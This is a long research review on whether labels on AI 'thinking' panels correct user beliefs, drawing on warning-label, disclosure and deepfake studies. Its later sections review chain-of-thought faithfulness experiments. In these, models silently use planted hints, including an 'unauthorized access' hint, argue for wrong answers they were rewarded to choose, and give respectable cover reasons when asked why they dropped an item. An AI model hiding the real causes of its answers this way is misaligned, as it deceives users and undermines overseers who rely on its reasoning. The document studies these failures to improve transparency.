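Before 2013, laboratory studies gave security researchers good reason to despair of browser warnings. Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues (2009), in *Crying Wolf*, had 100 people look up information online and showed them certificate warnings along the way. On their bank's site, 90% of those using Firefox 2 clicked through the warning, as did 55% of those using the redesigned Firefox 3. Akhawe and Felt's field data looked much better. These are the shares of warnings that people clicked through:

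| Type of warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate problem | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Lab studies probably make warnings look less effective than they are. In a repeat of the 2009 experiment, more than 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them, either because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. The field data are limited in a different way, because they show whether people left the page but not whether they understood why.

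All of these warnings filled the page and made people choose before they could go on. Making it even harder to continue didn't seem to help. Chrome users had to click twice to get past a malware warning and Firefox users only once, yet Chrome users continued about three times as often. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once, when the warning appears, and then click as many times as they need to. An interruption may work because it gives people a moment to decide.

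A warning's accuracy and rarity also affect whether people heed it. Malware warnings were almost always right, while certificate warnings were often false alarms caused by badly configured websites. People who see many false alarms may learn to ignore real warnings too. Chrome users clicked through the most common certificate error 81.8% of the time, and half of those who did so took less than about two seconds. They clicked through warnings about expired certificates, a rarer error, 57.4% of the time, and took longer to do so.

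Part of Chrome's 70.2% clickthrough rate may come from repeated warnings. Firefox could store a user's decision to accept a site, while Chrome showed the warning again at every visit. Akhawe and Felt give the example of a user who leaves one suspicious site and visits another nine times. The same behavior produces a clickthrough rate of 50% in Firefox (one of two warnings) and 90% in Chrome (nine of ten).

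People respond better to a warning that describes the particular problem. Chrome named the certificate error in the warning's main text, and the click-through rate varied by 24 points depending on the error. Firefox listed the errors only in a later dialog, where roughly 80% to 88% of people confirmed regardless of the error. *Warnings and Disclosures* (Andrews, 2011), a chapter in a US Food and Drug Administration guide, reports that people understand specific information in advertising better than general advice such as "read the label", and disclosures of ten words or fewer better than longer ones.

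Product warnings also tend to work, though modestly. Andrews describes a meta-analysis of 15 studies in which warnings made people behave more safely overall, despite backfiring in a few cases. In 2004, Jennifer Argo and Kelley Main combined more than 40 studies to find which features made warnings more effective. Vivid designs and labels on the product itself got more attention, but none of the features they examined improved comprehension.

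The largest of these analyses suggests that warnings change behavior more when they ask for something easy, such as wearing gloves, than something hard, such as giving up smoking. *The effectiveness of warning labels for consumers* (Purmehdi and colleagues, 2017) combined 243 results from 66 articles and compared labels that aim to make people cut down or stop, as on cigarettes, with labels that explain how to use a product safely. The two kinds did about equally well at getting attention (correlations of 0.32 and 0.35) and at changing judgments (0.22 and 0.21). For behavior, the correlation was 0.18 for cutting down and 0.39 for safe use. Squaring these gives the share of the variation in behavior associated with the warning, about 3% and 15%.

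Restaurant hygiene grades seem easy to notice, understand and act on. Since 1998, restaurants in Los Angeles County have posted a letter grade where customers can see it before they sit down, and customers who dislike the grade can eat somewhere else. The economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that the grades had cut hospital admissions for foodborne illness by about 20%, and the case became a popular example of effective disclosure.

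Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined the 20% figure in 2019 with better data. They pointed out that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state shortly before the grades began, so illness was likely to fall anyway. They found the same apparent improvement in other Southern California counties, which hadn't changed their grading. This is strong evidence against the 20% figure, though diners may still have used the grades to choose where to eat. Ho had earlier found that nearly every restaurant in San Diego had an A, so the grades there were little help in choosing between restaurants.

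### When disclosure makes advice worse

A notice that fails usually has no effect, but Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore showed in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005) that disclosure can also leave people worse off. In their experiment, one group guessed the value of the coins in several jars, which they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who could examine the jars more closely sent them suggestions. The guessers earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the guess was accurate, while others had a conflict of interest because they earned more when it was high.

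Advisers suggested an average of about $16 when they had no conflict of interest, about $20 when they had a secret one, and about $24 when the guessers knew about it. Guessers who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. They earned less than guessers who didn't know, and their advisers earned more.

Cain and colleagues offer two explanations for the advisers' behavior. Advisers who expect the guesser to discount their suggestion may raise it to compensate. They may also feel that once they have warned the guesser, they are morally free to pursue their own interests. The guessers knew the advice was too high, but they went wrong because they couldn't tell by how much and the adviser's number still influenced their guesses.

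In later experiments, Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that clients trusted advice less after a disclosure but felt more pressure to follow it, because refusing could look like accusing the adviser of dishonesty. The pressure eased when clients could decide in private or when someone other than the adviser made the disclosure.

### What carries over to a reasoning display

The findings on attention and habituation probably apply to reasoning displays with little change. A fixed warning under every panel is more like Internet Explorer's passive box than Firefox's full-page warning. It doesn't interrupt the reader, it appears whether or not anything is wrong, and it can't describe a specific fault in the summary above it. Standing disclaimers on AI answers have the same features.

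But a provider can't copy the successful browser warnings without knowing which summaries misreport the trace or which traces misrepresent the model. Firefox could interrupt people because its list of dangerous sites kept the interruptions rare. If a provider interrupted people at every answer, they would soon learn to click through.

Users also lack an obvious safe choice. Someone who leaves a phishing site avoids the danger even without understanding it. Someone who doubts a reasoning summary usually can't compare it with the trace. They can still check the answer by looking up a source or redoing a calculation, and stop counting the summary as evidence for it. A notice that recommends such a check would be closer to a safe-use label, while one that only advises people to trust the summary less would be closer to a cigarette label. The comparison is loose, since Purmehdi and colleagues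 studied consumer products, but it is a reason to give people something to do.

A warning's effect also depends on the product's reputation. In research that Andrews reviews, a disclosure about high levels of fat or salt corrected people's impressions of margarine whether or not they knew much about nutrition. For soup, which people consider healthy, the effect depended on how much they knew. A fluent, sensible summary of AI reasoning also makes a good impression, so the effect of a warning about it may likewise depend on what readers already know. Purmehdi and colleagues also found that labels had stronger effects when a wider campaign had prepared people for them, whereas providers' current documentation prepares users for the opposite message.

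The guessers didn't discount the advice enough, even though they knew it was too high. Users who read a general notice are likely to have a worse version of the same problem, because they don't know in which direction to adjust.

The finding about advisers' exaggeration applies less well to AI summaries. The advisers exaggerated because they knew their clients had heard a warning, but a summarizer model ordinarily has no information about the notice under the panel. The social pressure that clients felt is probably weaker for users too, since few people worry about insulting software. The panel's designers do know about the notice, and they might feel freer to keep a persuasive first-person account with a disclaimer beneath it. That is only a guess, because Cain and colleagues studied individual advisers, not product teams.

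Having to disclose something can also improve people's behavior. Sah and Loewenstein reported in *Nothing to Declare* (2014) that most advisers who could choose whether to accept a conflict of interest rejected it if accepting meant having to disclose it. Similarly, a provider required to print an embarrassing notice under every panel might prefer to fix the panel.

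## Does labelling the display as a summary correct what users believe?

The simplest disclosure a provider could make is to add the word "summary" to a panel headed "Thinking". Its effect depends on what people believe when they see the panel without it and which of those beliefs the word can change.

### What the panel does without a label

In *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026), 234 people in the US brought two personal problems to a chatbot: a habit they wanted to improve and a recent situation that had upset them. One group got only the chatbot's advice. Two other groups first saw a pane of "thinking" with an animation for five seconds, and the text stressed empathy for one group and expertise for the other. One of the expertise texts included a promise of "evidence-based strategies and insights from psychological studies".

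This text played no part in producing the advice. The researchers generated it with a separate prompt, which asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for a sentence or two about the chatbot's values and intentions. They used the same prompt for the advice in all three groups. The pane was therefore a surrogate account with no connection at all to the process it seemed to describe, and it still changed how people rated the chatbot:

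| Average rating | No thinking shown | Empathy text | Expertise text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional responsiveness (0 to 100) | 35.2 | 49.1 | 39.2 |
| Understanding and trust (0 to 100) | 61.7 | 65.4 | 71.6 |
| Overall empathy (0 to 100) | 45.8 | 55.6 | 52.2 |
| Warmth (1 to 7) | 4.0 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Competence (1 to 7) | 5.2 | 5.3 | 5.6 |

Compared with showing no thinking, the empathy text raised ratings for emotional responsiveness, overall empathy and warmth. The expertise text raised ratings for understanding and trust by about ten points, or a little over a third of a standard deviation. The differences in competence ratings could easily be due to chance.

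Some participants also drew conclusions about where the advice came from. One wrote that the "thoughts" confirmed that the chatbot used what it considered reliable sources. Another was glad to have seen "the chatbot's thought process in formulating the answer". The text they had both read was a statement of good intentions. A few people were disappointed because the pane had led them to expect something strategic and personal, but the advice was basic. Poor advice can reveal that a display is misleading, but good advice would probably have strengthened the false belief.

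Part of the effect may come from the pane's five-second pause. Only the groups that saw the pane had this pause, and many participants took it as a sign of effort. But the pause can't explain why the empathy text scored ten points higher than the expertise text on emotional responsiveness. Both texts also differ from the Paris summary, which describes steps rather than values. People asking for help with their feelings may respond more to tone than people asking about a capital city do.

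An explanation can persuade people even when it contains no information. In 1978, Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz had someone ask to cut in line at a photocopier to copy five pages. When the person gave no reason, 60% of people agreed. When the person added "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing, 93% agreed, about as many as when the person gave a real reason. But with twenty pages, the empty reason made no difference, perhaps because people listen more carefully when a favor is more inconvenient.

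Malin Eiband and colleagues ran a similar comparison with software in 2019. They gave 30 people a prototype food-recommendation app with a real explanation, an empty "placebo" explanation or none. The placebo explanations produced about as much trust as the real ones, but this is weak evidence because each group was so small.

Real explanations can also mislead people about how much they have understood. Most people think they know how a zipper works until someone asks them to explain it, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. In 2021, Michael Chromik and colleagues looked for the same illusion in people without technical training, 40 in supervised sessions and 107 online, who studied explanations of an AI system's individual predictions. The participants became less confident that they understood the system once the researchers examined their understanding. A label doesn't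 test users' understanding, so it may leave this overconfidence in place.

### Four possible labels

In the Paris example, a hidden instruction made the answer short, but according to the panel the reason was that the fact is well known. A provider could put any of these labels on that panel:

| Label | False belief it corrects | What the user may still believe |
|---|---|---|
| "This is a summary" | The panel shows the model's reasoning word for word | The summary kept the main reason, so the answer is short because the fact is well known |
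| "Another model wrote this summary" | The "I" in the panel is the model that answered | The other model reported the main reason correctly |
| "This summary leaves parts out" | The panel shows everything that mattered | The full text would give the real reason |
| "The text summarized here may not show what decided the answer" | The reasoning in the panel must have produced the answer | The model that answered wrote the panel |

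"This is a summary" is the weakest of these because people expect a summary to keep what matters. Users who see the label learn that the text is shorter than the original, but they can still assume that it includes the main reason for the answer. Anthropic encourages that assumption by telling developers that its summaries preserve "the key ideas" of the model's thinking. For its older models, the label would also be slightly inaccurate, since the first few lines are more detailed than the rest and nothing marks where the condensing begins.

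Naming the second model clarifies who "I" refers to, but may not make users much more careful. People rely on meeting minutes taken by someone else, usually without harm. To draw the right conclusion, users would also need to know that the second model can make its own mistakes.

The label about omissions works well if the trace mentioned the developer's instruction and the summarizer dropped it. A user who takes the label seriously will then stop treating the well-known fact as the whole explanation. But if the trace never mentioned the instruction, the label leads the user to look for the missing reason in the omitted text, which doesn't contain it either.

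All the labels that describe only the summary imply that a complete account of the model's reasons exists somewhere and that the user is seeing a reduced copy. A user who believes them may become more confident that the raw trace would explain the answer. Only the label about what decided the answer contradicts this, and it is also the hardest to understand. Most people have no reason to suspect that a system could write out its reasoning and still leave out why it answered as it did. Some will probably read the label as a general reminder that AI makes mistakes.

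A provider could try to cover everything with a label such as "Another model wrote this summary. It leaves parts out, and the original text may not show what decided the answer." That is 20 words, and Andrews reports that disclosures work best at half that length. If there is room for only one line, the best choice is probably "This may not show what decided the answer." Those eight words cover both a reason that the summarizer dropped and one that was never in the trace, and the user doesn't need to know which happened. Users may still be wrong about who wrote the panel, but that does less harm once they have stopped taking its explanation on trust.

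### A label in the documentation

In June 2026, the developer Patrick McCanna tried to inspect the reasoning of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which saves a log of each session on the user's computer. McCanna recounts in *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic* that the log's thinking blocks contained no readable text, only about 600 characters of encrypted reasoning. McCanna then learned from the documentation that the reasoning Claude Code displays on screen is a summary.

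Anthropic's documentation did disclose that the text was a summary. McCanna called the documentation "awfully indirect". In the Hacker News discussion, *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output*, one commenter replied that the explanation is in the first sentence under a bold heading, "Summarized thinking". Others wrote that everyone had known for a long time. Another, who used a different tool with OpenAI's models, asked whether the thinking it showed was "also a summary". Someone else had assumed that the model wrote the text afterwards, when asked how it had reached its answer. These people chose to comment and don't represent users in general. But they are mostly technical readers, who are more likely than most users to read documentation, and they still disagreed about what the text was.

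Claude Code's screen gave users little help in recognising that the display was a summary. When folded, it reads "Thinking (ctrl+o to expand)", according to *Always show thinking*, a page about a modification that keeps the reasoning display open. A Korean blogger, judekim, quotes Claude Code's user documentation as inviting people to press those keys and "see the internal reasoning". If the quotation is accurate, Anthropic has described the same text as a summary to developers and as the reasoning itself to users.

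Anthropic's sample programs also label the summary inconsistently. One prints it after "Thinking:", while another, on the page *Extended thinking*, prints it after "Thinking summary:". In both programs, the data field that holds the summary is named "thinking". That name is a kind of label too, and developers see it whenever they work with the code, whereas they may read a documentation page only once. A field named "thinking_summary" would have been hard to misunderstand.

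McCanna was concerned that developers might promise someone an audit trail, a record of why an agent acted as it did. A company could save its logs for months and learn only after something went wrong that they contain no readable reasoning. A line in the log file saying so would prevent this, because whoever set up the logging would see it on the first day.

The documentation also left McCanna believing that the hidden text is the model's real reasoning, which may be false. The post contrasts the summary with "the actual thinking that drove the model's actions" and compares summarizing to saving an image in a format that loses detail. This comparison treats the original as a perfect record and the copying as the only problem. A few commenters objected that even the raw text may not reflect how the model reached its answer. One post can't show how most people would respond, and McCanna was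 writing about missing records rather than faithfulness. Still, one would expect this misunderstanding from a disclosure that describes only the summary.

### A label inside a panel that few people open

A label on the screen would reach people who never read documentation, but perhaps not if it is inside the folded panel. In April 2026, Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied to a user's complaint on GitHub that a new setting hid thinking from the interface "since most people don't look at it". Hiding it also made Claude Code faster, because Anthropic no longer had to produce the summaries. Users could restore them by turning on "showThinkingSummaries".

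Cherny gave no figures, and people who use an agent to write software may behave differently from people who chat with an assistant. How many people look at the text also depends on how well the interface hides it. *Always show thinking* mentions 195 reactions to a related request on GitHub, so the display has some committed readers.

If Cherny is roughly right, most users would never see a label inside the open panel, but people who don't read the account can't pick up its false details either. The Paris user who leaves the panel folded won't read that the answer is short because the fact is well known. They will still see the heading and perhaps a timer or an animation, and Cox and colleagues' participants took a short pause as evidence of care. Only a label in the heading can reach these users. The provider could add one by changing "Thinking" to "Thinking summary".

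Those who do open the panel may rely on it heavily, and users who rely on it have the most to gain from knowing that it shows a summary. One person who replied to Cherny stops Claude whenever the text shows it going in the wrong direction. Another runs small programs that scan the text and interrupt the agent at certain words, such as "pragmatic", which this user takes as a sign that Claude is about to choose a poor shortcut. If a summarizer wrote the text, the programs are reacting to the summarizer's choice of words, and a change to the summarizer could stop them from working without anyone noticing.

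Users would also see the label all day and soon pay less attention to it. This habituation matters less here than for most warnings, because the text is a summary for every answer and users need to learn that only once. Habituation is a bigger problem for a label about what decided the answer, because users have to apply that label each time they read an explanation.

Wherever a provider puts the label, its staff would have to use the label's wording too. In the post about the new setting, Cherny first referred to "thinking summaries" and then told people who analyze their saved sessions that they wouldn't find "raw thinking" there while the setting was on. A reader could easily conclude that turning the setting off would save the raw trace in those sessions, but no setting does that.

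### When people believe the label and use the content anyway

Cox and colleagues compared different thinking texts but didn't test the effect of a label. Experiments on deepfakes, videos in which AI makes someone appear to say or do something they never did, give some idea of what effect a label has once people have read and believed it.

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed people a one-minute video of John Carter, a fictional local official, who seemed to admit in a bar that he had taken a bribe. Some viewers first read a general warning that deepfakes exist. Others read a specific warning that someone had identified this particular video as a deepfake. A control group saw a version in which noise from a slot machine covered the admission. Everyone then rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not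 guilty) to 3 (definitely guilty), with 0 for "impossible to say". In the second of three experiments, with 275 people, the results included these:

| What people saw | Average guilt rating | Judged him guilty because of the video |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfake, no warning | 2.14 | 86.5% |
| Deepfake, general warning | 0.73 | 62.5% |
| Deepfake, specific warning | 0.62 | 47.1% |
| Admission covered by noise | −0.29 | 10.4% |

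One can estimate how much of the video's influence the specific warning removed by dividing the drop in the guilt rating by the full effect of the unlabeled video:

$$\frac{2.14 - 0.62}{2.14 - (-0.29)} = \frac{1.52}{2.43} \approx 0.63.$$

So the warning removed a little under two-thirds of the effect. Disbelief in the warning doesn't fully explain the rest. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 people who got the specific warning agreed that the video was a deepfake, but 28 of those 52 still judged Carter guilty based on what he said in it. In the third experiment, in which a vegan influencer seemed to confess to eating meat, 15 of the 30 people who accepted the warning still judged the influencer guilty based on the confession.

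Larger studies found similar results. Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, ran two experiments with 1,250 people each, in which a deepfake witness accused a politician of a hit-and-run. A warning that the content was "likely to be false" stayed on screen for at least five seconds. It lowered guilt ratings, but they stayed well above those of people who had seen no video. The second experiment added a voiceover describing the witness's history of fraud convictions, but the voiceover and warning together only halved the video's effect. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, found that fact-checks didn't fully repair the damage to politicians' reputations either.

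Carter, the man in the experiments, is fictional, so nobody could be right or wrong about his guilt. Some viewers may have treated the confession as part of the story, as people do when they accept that a film's villain is guilty while knowing he is played by an actor. Clark and Lewandowsky don't think this happened much, because nothing in the viewers' written explanations suggested it, but they concede they can't rule it out.

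A filmed confession is also more vivid than a paragraph about Paris, so users may find the paragraph easier to set aside. In other ways, though, it is harder to correct beliefs with a summary label. Before watching, the deepfake viewers read an explicit warning that the video was fake. The word "summary" gives users no reason to think that anything in the panel is false.

The general warning made no detectable difference to whether people thought the video was fake, yet it lowered their guilt ratings almost as much as the specific warning did. The eight-word label, "This may not show what decided the answer", is also a general warning, because it can't identify a specific fault in the account above it. It might make users more cautious about panels without much changing their beliefs about any one answer.

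Warnings can also make people doubt genuine material. When Clark and Lewandowsky put the specific warning on a genuine video, the average guilt rating was 1.29, compared with 2.18 without a warning. In Spearing and colleagues' second experiment, people who had read the warning also trusted the voiceover less. A label on the reasoning could similarly make users doubt an accurate summary, or a correct answer next to it. Conversely, some research that Spearing and colleagues cite suggests that when a platform labels some misleading items, people assume the unlabeled ones are accurate. If only some apps label their summaries, users may mistake the unlabeled summaries for raw traces.

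Labels on retouched photographs resemble a summary label more closely, because they describe how an image was processed without calling it false. Since 2017, France has required the words "photographie retouchée" on commercial photographs edited to change a model's figure. In 2013, Marika Tiggemann and colleagues tested similar labels on fashion advertisements. Women felt worse about their bodies after seeing the advertisements, with or without a label. Those who often compared their looks with other people's felt even worse when the label named the altered body part. Elisa Danthinne, Francesca Giorgianni and Rachel Rodgers reviewed the research in 2020 and found little evidence that such labels protect body image. But these studies measured feelings, and a woman can believe that a photograph is retouched and still wish she looked like it. A label on a reasoning panel has to change only what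 people believe.

### Why a correction leaves a gap

People can keep relying on information they know to be false, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. In a 1994 experiment by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later correction stated that the closet had been empty. Many readers remembered the correction but still used the paint and gas to explain the smoke and explosions. They relied on the paint and gas much less when a later report gave them another cause, arson.

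The usual explanation, which Spearing and colleagues also offer, is that people build a mental model of an event, and a correction that removes the cause leaves a gap in it. People find the gap uncomfortable, so they fill it with whatever information they have, including the information they were supposed to discard.

This fits the Paris user's case fairly well. The label "This may not show what decided the answer" casts doubt on the panel's explanation but doesn't offer another, so a user who wonders why the answer is so short is left with the panel's. The theory suggests adding another possible cause, such as "Instructions you can't see may have shaped this answer." The app's developer may not know whether such instructions decided a particular answer, but does know whether the app has them, and could leave the line out if it doesn't.

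## What could a provider truthfully say about the fidelity of its accounts?

A provider could truthfully print "This may not show what decided the answer" without testing anything, because "may" makes it true of almost any account. Users would learn more if the provider told them how often its accounts are wrong and in what way, but it would need measurements to do so. Researchers have tested fairly often whether traces reflect what produced an answer, but they have hardly tested whether summaries match the traces, since usually only the provider has both texts.

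### The hint experiment of 2025

Yanda Chen and colleagues ran the best-known test of faithfulness on two models that were then new, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. As Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) explains, the test had four steps:

1. The researchers asked a model a multiple-choice question and recorded its answer, say D.
2. They asked the question again with a hint in the prompt. One hint said that a Stanford professor favored a certain answer. Another looked like the question's metadata and contained an answer, say C.
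3. They kept the cases in which the model had used the hint, for instance by switching from D to C.
4. They checked whether the trace mentioned the hint.

The result is a share of the cases from the third step:

$$\text{faithfulness rate} = \frac{\text{cases in which the model used the hint and the trace mentions it}}{\text{cases in which the model used the hint}}.$$

The rate was 25% for Claude and 39% for R1. For more troubling hints, such as a message telling the model it had gained unauthorized access to the answer, the rate was 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The unfaithful traces were substantially longer than the faithful ones, so the models weren't leaving the hints out to save space.

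The researchers then trained Claude to use its reasoning more on difficult math and coding problems, hoping that the traces would become more faithful. The rate rose but leveled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In a further experiment, they rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to do this in over 99% of cases, but in most test setups their traces mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. Often the trace argued for the wrong answer instead. For example, a model might write a long argument that fish increases cancer risk because a hint pointed to fish among four options.

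The test is convincing because the researchers planted the hint themselves, so they know what changed the answer. The hidden instruction in the Paris example is the same kind of cause. But the rate covers only one planted cause at a time, and a trace that mentions the hint may still be wrong about everything else. The questions were also easy enough for the models to answer without writing out their reasoning. Anthropic suggests that on harder tasks a model may have to write down what it relies on.

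### The same test with newer models

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs. The faithfulness rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers, so someone reading the raw trace was much more likely to learn about the hint than someone reading only the answer.

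These rates look far better than those of 2025, but some of the difference may come from how researchers decide whether a trace "mentions" a hint. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, scored the same 10,276 traces in three ways. The first searched for phrases such as "the professor suggested". The second also had a panel of three language models judge the traces where the search found nothing. In the third, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each trace treated the hint as a reason for the answer.

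| Share of traces scored as faithful | Phrase search | Search and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6% | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5% | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5% | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 26.5% | 37.1% | 39.7% |
| All 12 models | 74.4% | 82.6% | 69.7% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models by the second method and seventh by the third. The methods disagreed most about hints that appealed to the model's tendency to go along with other people's opinions. The search and panel together judged 97.3% of these traces faithful, while Claude Sonnet 4 judged 53.9% faithful. If a trace notes that a professor favors C and then argues for C on other grounds, the phrase search counts it as faithful, but a judge looking for the real reason may not.

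Young doesn't claim any of the three methods is correct. But the strictest seems the most suitable for a notice to users, because someone who opens the panel wants to know why the model chose C, and a passing reference to a professor doesn't explain that.

### Putting the cause into the trace

Hint experiments put the cause of an answer in the prompt, but Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, put it in the trace. They asked three open-weight models for lists that almost always include Einstein, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They then inserted a sentence at the start of the trace, and the model carried on as if it had written the sentence. One version gave a mild reason to avoid Einstein, that pseudoscientific groups had co-opted his name, and the other gave the reason that Einstein was human and the model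 hated humans. Afterwards, they asked the model why Einstein wasn't on the list.

The experiment covered 50 kinds of list and 45,000 generated lists, 15,000 of them without an inserted sentence. In those 15,000, the expected item appeared more than 99% of the time.

| Model | Item still listed, mild reason | Item still listed, hateful reason | Model disclosed the mild reason | Model disclosed the hateful reason |
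|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.6% | 26.4% | 35.3% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 7.1% | 8.1% | 70.9% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.9% | 7.8% | 14.2% | 1.0% |

The left half of the table is good news for reasoning displays. Adding one sentence to the trace removed Einstein from most lists, so a trace's text can have a large effect on the answer.

The right half covers the explanations the chatbot gives when a user asks for them. Averaged over both reasons and all three models, only about 24% of these explanations disclosed the inserted reason. The others typically gave a more respectable one, such as covering a range of scientific fields. A user who doubts the panel and asks "Why did you leave this out?" may therefore get a second misleading account.

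But the experiment doesn't show that traces omit causes, because the cause was in the trace, where anyone with access to the raw text could have read it. The disclosure rates may also be too low. Hao and colleagues counted an explanation only if it both repeated the inserted reason and presented it as the model's own. They also seem to have asked the question after all 30,000 altered runs, even though DeepSeek-R1 often kept the item on the list and so had no omission to explain.

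### Reasoning that continues after the answer

A trace can name the right considerations and still give a false impression of when the model reached its answer. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, looked for this in nine open-weight models on seven sets of problems. After each written step, they used the model's internal state to estimate the probability it gave to the correct answer. Once that probability passed 0.3, they treated the model as having settled. They then checked whether the answer had appeared in the text yet. For a trace of $T$ steps, the agreement score is

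$$A = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\left[s_t = c_t\right],$$

where $s_t$ is 1 if the model has settled by step $t$, $c_t$ is 1 if the text has already given the answer, and both are otherwise 0. The bracket counts 1 when they match. Take an invented trace of ten steps in which the model settles at step 3 but writes the answer only at step 8. The two agree at steps 1 and 2 and again from step 8 on, so the score is 5 out of 10.

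The average score was 61.9%, but scores depended heavily on the problems. Llama 3.1 8B scored 91.4% on a set of logic puzzles, while Qwen2.5-32B scored 4.4% on a set of planning problems. Of the mismatches the researchers detected, 58.0% were steps the model wrote after it had settled on an answer. When they replaced the text of these steps, the models got about as many answers right as before, whereas replacing other steps reduced accuracy more. So most of these late steps probably had no effect on the answer.

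The 58.0% is a share of the mismatches, which can overlap, but it would be easy to misquote in a notice as the share of all reasoning that is padding. The score also measures only timing. A mathematician may see at once that a theorem is true, spend an hour writing the proof, and still give the right reasons. Li and colleagues tracked only the correct answer, so they could have missed a model that had settled on a wrong one. Their models were small, with at most 32 billion parameters, and several weren't reasoning models.

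### Right answers with invalid steps

Even in mathematics, where a reader can check the steps, a correct answer can come with an invalid trace. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) studied this with artificial word problems that a program can check in full. They trained very small models only on valid solutions to problems that took up to 15 operations, then gave them longer ones. The share of correct answers with an invalid trace rose from 0.5% at 15 operations to 7.5% at 20 and 31.6% at 23.

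A wrong step can still lead to the right answer. In one of the made-up problems, each salt marsh has 21 manatees and each manatee has 21 salivary glands. To find how many organs a manatee has, the model should add the number of glands to another number. If it adds the number of manatees instead, the sum and the final answer are still right, but the trace is no longer a derivation. In problems with 23 operations, about half of the invalid traces had no errors of form or arithmetic, and the program caught them only by comparing each step with the problem.

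The researchers also trained a model on solutions copied from unrelated problems. It never wrote a valid trace, yet it solved 82% of problems of familiar length. A model that wrote no trace solved 88%, so the copied steps evidently weren't helping.

Puduppully and colleagues say they didn't measure faithfulness. A trace could be invalid because it accurately records a muddled calculation, or valid without having affected the answer. Their models are also much smaller than commercial ones. The study still gives a provider reason to be cautious about its own tests, because a model that produces valid traces on familiar problems may not do so on harder ones.

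### The missing evidence on summaries

All of these experiments used raw traces, but users of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini see summaries. Outsiders can measure little about those summaries beyond whether one arrives and how long it is.

The reasoning summary doesn't always arrive. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, had GPT-5.4 predict how the European Court of Human Rights would rule in recent freedom of expression cases. The summary was empty in 50% of cases with a basic prompt, 20% with a prompt that included an expert's step-by-step method, and 7% when the model first worked out a method from the court's own guide. OpenAI still billed an average of about 1,700 to 3,550 reasoning tokens per case. The study was small, with 30 cases, so the percentages would fit 15, 6 and 2 empty summaries. The researchers didn't score the summaries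 that did arrive, because they saw "nothing reliable to score".

Summaries were missing less often in a larger study. Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026), in *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, asked the model to suggest 20 scholarly references for each of 1,000 papers, once at low reasoning effort and once at high. The reasoning summary was missing in 138 of the low-effort runs and 101 of the high-effort ones. The median summary length was 74 words at low effort and 248 at high. A provider that promises users a view of the reasoning should know how often the summary is missing.

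Mobini and colleagues also scored how much checking each summary described, such as checking whether a publication existed or had the right authors. The model had no search tool, so any check relied on what it remembered. At high effort, the summaries described more checking, and the researchers could verify more of the references (84.8% against 78.3%). Within each effort level, however, the references weren't consistently better when the summary described more checking. A summary's description of the model verifying its sources is therefore weak evidence that the sources exist. The summaries may still have been accurate, since the traces may have contained the same remarks.

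Some evidence also favors summaries. Mobini and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with five open-weight models, in which judges tried to tell right answers from wrong ones. Summaries gave the judges most of the useful information in the full traces when they couldn't see the original question, but added little when they could. However, those summaries came from open models, not from the summarizers that OpenAI or Anthropic use.

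### What would support "key ideas"?

Anthropic gives no figure to support its statement that summaries preserve "the key ideas" of Claude's thinking, and it doesn't explain what counts as a key idea. The claim may well be true, and Anthropic has the texts it would need to test it. It could take a sample of traces from ordinary use and have people list the key ideas in each before they see the summary. They would then work out two shares:

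$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{key ideas that the summary keeps}}{\text{key ideas in the trace}}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{statements in the summary that the trace supports}}{\text{statements in the summary}}.$$

In the Paris example, recall falls if the summarizer drops the developer's instruction, and precision falls if it invents the thought about the city's charm. A provider would need to report both measures, because a summary can keep every key idea and still add false ones.

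Even a recall of 95% might not be reassuring, since the missing 5% could include the ideas that decided the answers. To find out, the provider could plant hints, as Chen and colleagues did, and follow them all the way to the panel:

$$P(\text{panel mentions hint}) = P(\text{trace mentions it}) \times P(\text{summary keeps it} \mid \text{trace mentions it}).$$

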